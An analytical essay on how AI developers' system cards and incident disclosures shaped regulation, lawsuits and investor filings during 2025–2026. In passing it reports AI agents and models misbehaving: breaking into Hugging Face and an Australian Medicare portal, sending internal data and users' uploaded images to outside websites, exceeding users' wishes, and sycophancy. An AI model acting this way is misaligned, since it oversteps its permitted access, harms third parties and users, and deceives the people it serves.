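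OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card only 12 days before it admitted the break-in, which makes the two disclosures useful to compare. Besides the warning about exceeding users' wishes, OpenAI reported in the card that GPT-5.6 Sol had been unable in testing to carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. Anthropic began its review because of the news that models had actually broken into another company, and it does not credit either statement in the card with prompting the review.

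OpenAI's reassurance may have been true, since a stronger prototype took part in the break-in. But anyone who relied on the card to judge how dangerous these tests were would have been misled, and other developers who relied on it would have had no reason to check their own tests.

The incidents later affected launch documents, including Anthropic's risk rating for Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. So disclosing incidents can improve the next system card, though there is less evidence that one company's system card improves another's.

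### Other reasons for similar disclosures

Legal duties are a good explanation for why every large developer now publishes something, but not for why Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish very different amounts, since the California and EU rules apply to all three. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice scored only slightly higher on the Transparency Index than those that did not. The White House accord on AI came in late September, too late to explain what happened in July.

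The disclosures resemble one another partly because the companies share staff and testers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and researchers often move among the companies. One of the lead researchers on the 2025 index took a job at Google before it was published. The companies also hire the same testers, so a result from the UK AI Security Institute can appear in both an Anthropic card and an OpenAI card without either company having copied the other. But staff and contractors had been moving around for years, so these ties don't explain why a company would start searching its records on July 23.

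The index offers some support for the idea that customer demand drives disclosure. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing what went into their models, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Business customers may ask harder questions. However, all four companies also prepared their own reports for the index, which raises scores whoever the customers are. And one company that declined to take part told the researchers that this type of transparency was inappropriate for businesses that sell to other businesses. Stanford HAI concludes that disclosure depends mostly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it, and less on incentives that the whole industry shares. That conclusion counts against both customer demand and imitation as explanations.

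Pressure from the press and peers fits OpenAI's behavior in July very well. Hugging Face went public first, and OpenAI then came under pressure from security researchers, executives and much of the AI industry to say more, according to Fortune (2026). This explanation fits Anthropic less well, because nobody outside the company seems to have known there was anything to report. Journalists would probably have asked every large developer whether it had checked, and Anthropic may have wanted an answer ready. But that pressure existed only because OpenAI had spoken publicly, so it is one of the ways imitation works rather than an alternative explanation.

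### Whether releases changed, or only documents

The July disclosures changed how the two companies test models. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI tightened controls on its research systems, which it said came at "the cost of research velocity". OpenAI also shut down the prototype and restricted access to it. These measures restricted the companies' own work, which makes them better evidence of a raised standard than a longer document would be.

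Evidence that either company delayed or canceled a release is harder to find. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 on September 1, six weeks after OpenAI's announcement, with a worse risk rating than its predecessor's. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra the same week. Either company might have launched sooner if not for the events of July, but neither has identified a launch that it gave up.

Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access in similar ways. In June, Anthropic reserved Mythos 5 for vetted partners and had Fable 5 pass risky requests to a weaker model. In July, OpenAI kept the most sensitive capabilities of GPT-5.6 for trusted users and let people retry blocked requests on a weaker model. This could be imitation, or it could be what any company would do with a model that is good at hacking but that most customers want for something else.

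Anthropic doesn't seem to count on rivals following its example. It added classifiers to Fable 5 that detect attempts to use the model to build other advanced AI models, because it worried about speeding up developers who might lack "commensurate safeguards". Two days after launch, it changed the classifiers to pass such requests to an older Claude model and updated the published card to match. It is unclear from the changelog whether criticism prompted the change.

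The most abrupt change to a release that summer came on June 12, when Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a US government export-control directive. Anthropic had launched both three days earlier with 300-odd pages of disclosures.

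## Whether regulators act on published risks

The US Commerce Department kept Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market until July 1 under the June 12 directive. This is weak evidence that regulators act on published risks, because officials who feared a model this good at hacking would probably have feared it without a system card.

The timing proves little, because developers launch models every few weeks and almost any official action comes soon after some launch disclosure. It is better evidence if officials cite the disclosure as their reason, or if a law borrows from it. The table lists the main official actions since mid-2025. "Incidents" include harm to users revealed by news reports and lawsuits, as well as those that companies disclosed themselves.

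| Date | Official action | What it mainly followed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | California's expert group on AI publishes its policy report | Launch disclosures, which it cites |
| July 2025 | The European Commission publishes its code of practice | Neither (the AI Act called for a code) |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) questions seven companies about companion chatbots and children | Incidents |
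| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | Launch disclosures, in part |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | California's law |
| April 2026 | US financial officials meet bank chiefs about Claude Mythos Preview | A launch disclosure |
| June 1, 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | Incidents |
| June 2026 | An executive order seeks early access to new models | Probably the Mythos Preview disclosure |
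| June 12, 2026 | The Commerce Department forces two Anthropic models off the market | A launch, but the role of the card is unclear |
| June 12, 2026 | 42 states subpoena OpenAI | Incidents |
| By July 2026 | The FTC opens an inquiry into AI developers | Unknown |
| August 2026 | 15 attorneys general write to OpenAI, and Alabama opens an investigation | An incident |
| September 29, 2026 | Companies sign the White House accord | Incidents |
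| October 14, 2026 | Eight states sue OpenAI | Incidents |
| November 2026 | Australia plans tighter AI rules | An incident disclosed late |

Launch disclosures seem to have contributed to slow work, such as drafting laws, while incidents set off investigations. Fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI two weeks after it admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. They told the company to preserve its records and to stop such tests until it could show they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. That announcement also described the experimental model as released, when OpenAI had only been testing it. The letter itself (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026) cited stories by Reuters and Tom's Hardware. These officials were reacting to the news, and probably few of them had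 read a system card.

### Mythos Preview and early access

Officials responded most clearly to a launch disclosure in April 2026, after Anthropic announced that it would withhold Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell had called in the heads of large US banks to discuss the threat. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model and published its own results.

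The case is unusual because Anthropic was giving up sales, which made its warning more believable than one in a card for a product that anyone can buy. Anthropic had also been talking to US officials privately, so those officials did not depend on the public announcement.

The June executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release. Anthropic had already given selected organizations early access to Mythos Preview, so the order fits the idea that one company's precaution becomes an expectation for all. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order says it creates no licensing requirement, but an October analysis in Lawfare, a national security law publication, called the result a licensing system in practice.

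A government that can test a model for a month has less need for a system card, so the standard for release may have risen in a way that makes published risks less important to regulators. Outsiders can't easily learn what the government finds. The Information reported that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

### The FTC inquiry

On September 30, the FTC, which enforces federal consumer protection law, confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers over risks to consumers. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) described this as the first official US regulatory action on rogue AI agents. The July incident disclosures may have prompted the investigation.

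*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC launched its investigation before OpenAI's model went rogue, so that incident cannot have caused it. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) says the investigation opened in the summer. The Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) cites a New York Post report that it had been underway for months. If all three are right, it began around June or early July.

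Launch disclosures could have prompted the FTC inquiry, since Anthropic and OpenAI both published major cards in June. But so could Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI or the 42 states' subpoena, which came the same month. No official has publicly named a card as the reason. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) relays an ABC News report that the inquiry concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts. That could cover almost anything a company tells its customers.

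After the July incidents, a senior FTC official told Reuters that the Hugging Face attack had made the matter more urgent and that the agency planned to compel documents and testimony from developers and METR. Brinsa (2026), a consultant, points out in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that investigators can now compare what a company knew on a given date with what it was telling customers. METR's files could be especially useful because METR has seen examples that Anthropic left out of its public Risk Report.

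*US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that the FTC's confirmation came a day after the White House accord. President Trump had repeatedly called fears about AI a hoax, but after two months of incident disclosures he met the companies' leaders and they agreed to voluntary standards. Amodei had also called for a slowdown that month, so the incidents were not the only pressure. In the same week, OpenAI delayed its newest model over safety concerns, the Associated Press reported. A delay is a more concrete change than a pledge, though a short one may not last longer than the news coverage.

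The accord became more specific on December 3, when the White House said that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors could supply the independent checking that system cards mostly lack, provided they can see the unpublished evidence and report what they find.

### How a voluntary practice became a duty

Laws offer better evidence that published risks influenced officials, because lawmakers leave a written record. California's expert group wrote in its June 2025 report that evidence of AI's contribution to weapons risks had grown since its March draft, citing in part what companies had reported about their own models. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, followed in September. The legislature wrote in its findings that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all reported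 enough.

California's law requires developers to publish a report at release, and they can put the required information in a system card or model card. Some companies had invented these cards for their own purposes, and the law made their basic contents compulsory.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU code of practice, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of the largest models, with the fullest duties for those with over $500 million in revenue | Large developers, defined much as in California | Companies that sign, although the AI Act binds others too |
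| At release | Publish a report, including a summary of catastrophic-risk tests and the role of outside evaluators | Publish a similar report | Send a detailed report to the EU's AI Office, and publish a summary where needed to reduce risk |
| After a serious incident | Tell the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Tell the state within 72 hours | Tell the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
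| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | AI Act duties began in August 2025, and fines became possible in August 2026 |

Companies can still do more than the law requires. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* separates the company's compliance framework for SB 53 from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company can relax when it likes. But if a large developer makes an important change to its compliance framework, California requires it to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

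SB 53 changes the norm for disclosure, and that change should last longer than a company's good intentions. It is much weaker evidence that the norm for safety has changed, because the law does not bar a company from releasing a dangerous model as long as the company reports the danger honestly.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature put a similar ban in the RAISE Act in 2025, but the amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated replaced most of the bill with California's approach of requiring publication. Officials in both states accepted publication in place of a stricter rule, as we would expect if publishing risks made them seem acceptable to regulators.

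System cards probably did not cause that retreat. Companies had lobbied hard against the stricter bills, and both governors worried about driving the industry away. But existing cards made publication an easy compromise, because the largest developers could accept a duty to do roughly what they already did. The EU code goes further by committing its signatories to release a model only if they judge the risk acceptable under criteria they set themselves.

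### What courts can do with a candid statement

A company that publishes a risk also creates evidence. Under US law, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters. As Brinsa explains, the FTC also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. These rules would probably work as follows for the kinds of things AI developers publish.

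| Statement | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| "Our chatbot is safe for teenagers" | An objective claim, so the company needs good evidence beforehand |
| "Attacks succeeded in 1% of our tests" | Lawful if the figure is correct and readers would not mistake what the test measured |
| "We believe the remaining risk is low" | An opinion, but misleading if the company has no reasonable basis for it |
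| "The agent could expose private data", when it already has | Risky, because readers may assume it has not happened |

The FTC can also act against *unfair* practices if it shows that they cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. A warning can help the company, because people who know about a danger may be able to avoid it. Refusing to look for dangers is also risky, because the FTC's policy on unfairness also mentions sellers who fail to produce critical information about their products.

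SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time, which should protect an honest forecast that turns out wrong. That exemption does not apply to the consumer protection laws that the states are using against OpenAI.

### The state suits against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states give examples of ChatGPT encouraging suicide and giving dangerous medical advice, and they say OpenAI told parents the product was suitable for teenagers. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them (Associated Press, *Eight U.S. states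 are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids*, 2026).

Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states also accuse OpenAI of failing to adequately disclose known risks, and that some of them want courts to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. If a court agreed, it would set a condition for development that no US disclosure law contains.

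In June, the Florida Attorney General's Office made a similar case in its *Complaint* (2026), arguing that consumers cannot avoid ChatGPT's dangers because OpenAI makes no effort to publicize them. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's system cards and the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The state has a stronger, narrower complaint that OpenAI's advertisements promote ChatGPT for health care and running a farm without mentioning that it can be wrong, and a warning in a system card does little for someone who has seen only the advertisements.

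The states also use OpenAI's candid statements as evidence, which complicates the view supported so far, that the law punishes false reassurance but not candor. Bernard and Hendrix report that the October suits cite OpenAI's admissions about Hugging Face, and that Iowa brings a separate claim over the company's testing of agents. Florida quotes a 2015 blog post in which Altman warned that a superhuman machine might wipe out humanity while pursuing some other goal. When Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, announced her suit, she quoted Altman's recent remark that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the technology's benefits, according to *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026).

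After OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update for *sycophancy*, the tendency of a chatbot to tell users what they want to hear, it explained publicly that training on users' approval had weakened the model's accuracy controls. According to The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, state attorneys general are treating that episode as a possible violation of consumer law. OpenAI's explanation was useful to other developers, and it also helped investigators decide what to examine.

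None of these states is suing OpenAI for being honest about risks, but a published admission makes it easier to prove that a company knew of a danger, and its lawyers care about that. Partly to avoid discouraging safety improvements, a federal rule of evidence generally stops plaintiffs from using improvements made after an injury to prove negligence. The rule does not protect a company that describes a danger before anyone is hurt.

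A company can save money by staying silent about a flaw if plaintiffs are unlikely to prove that it knew. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flaw has a 10% chance of leading to a lawsuit. If the company is sued after publishing the flaw, it expects to pay $50 million. If it is sued after staying silent, it expects to pay $200 million when plaintiffs can prove that it knew and $30 million when they can't. Publishing then costs $5 million on average. Silence costs $11.5 million on average if plaintiffs have a 50% chance of proving knowledge, but only $4.7 million if their chance is 10%. Any sales lost by publishing would make silence more attractive.

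Subpoenas and whistleblowers discourage companies from staying silent about known risks by making it more likely that someone can prove what they knew. The 15 attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents and not to retaliate against employees who report harmful conduct. Alabama then subpoenaed the company's records, according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026).

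There is little sign so far that legal pressure has silenced OpenAI. On September 25, after the letter and the subpoena, it disclosed that its agents had sent internal data to outside websites, including 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded, as Brinsa recounts. But nobody can count the disclosures that companies decided not to make. OpenAI was also under intense scrutiny by then and may have expected the facts to come out anyway. A smaller developer that nobody is watching could decide not to disclose.

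### Risks for investors

Share offerings show how much companies disclose when investors can sue them over omissions. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus, filed on October 26, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. A chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's.

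Anthropic's prospectus says that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It warns that an accident with any developer's model could bring public anger and strict rules that hurt Anthropic's business. That gives Anthropic a selfish reason to want its rivals to be careful.

The State of AI, a publication about the industry, argues that warning of existential risk used to have little downside for Anthropic because it set the company apart from its competitors. In a prospectus, the same warning becomes a legal statement. Anthropic included it despite the threat of lawsuits because leaving it out would also have been risky.

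Securities law also discourages vague warnings. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for warning that outsiders might misuse its data when they already had. That may be one reason Anthropic was franker about its age checks in its prospectus than on its help page. Ball calls this kind of gap the "Audience Inversion", in which disclosures become more specific the further the reader is from the people who bear the risk.

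The filing's length and the legal liability attached to it did not satisfy critics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that Anthropic played down the danger considerably and mentioned existential risk only briefly. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objected that the filing contains little about risks to people other than investors, and called for a second prospectus for the public. His complaint is partly about the form, since a prospectus presents even a catastrophe as a risk to the share price. But his proposal is sensible. If the public could hold companies responsible for what they leave out, as investors can, companies would have less to gain from staying silent.

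### A breach reported months later

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. Information Age reported that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November the government was planning a crackdown on AI.

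OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in much sooner than it did in the Australian case, but the attorneys general still wrote to it within two weeks. It also faced an official response in Australia, where its delay had left the government unaware for months that someone needed to check the portal. The cases also differ in that one victim was a company and the other a national government, so comparing them can't show how much of Australia's anger was about the delay.

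The new disclosure laws might not have shortened the delay before disclosure. California mostly limits reportable incidents to those involving death, injury or catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A data breach with minor effects could easily fall outside that definition. A reporting deadline also helps only after the company has noticed the incident, and Anthropic took months to notice its own.

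When OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach matters because it published its first card for GPT-5.6 in late June. If it already knew about the breach, it was telling customers about the risks of its newest agent while a government it had harmed was still unaware. Otherwise, it was describing those risks without knowing what one of its agents had already done.
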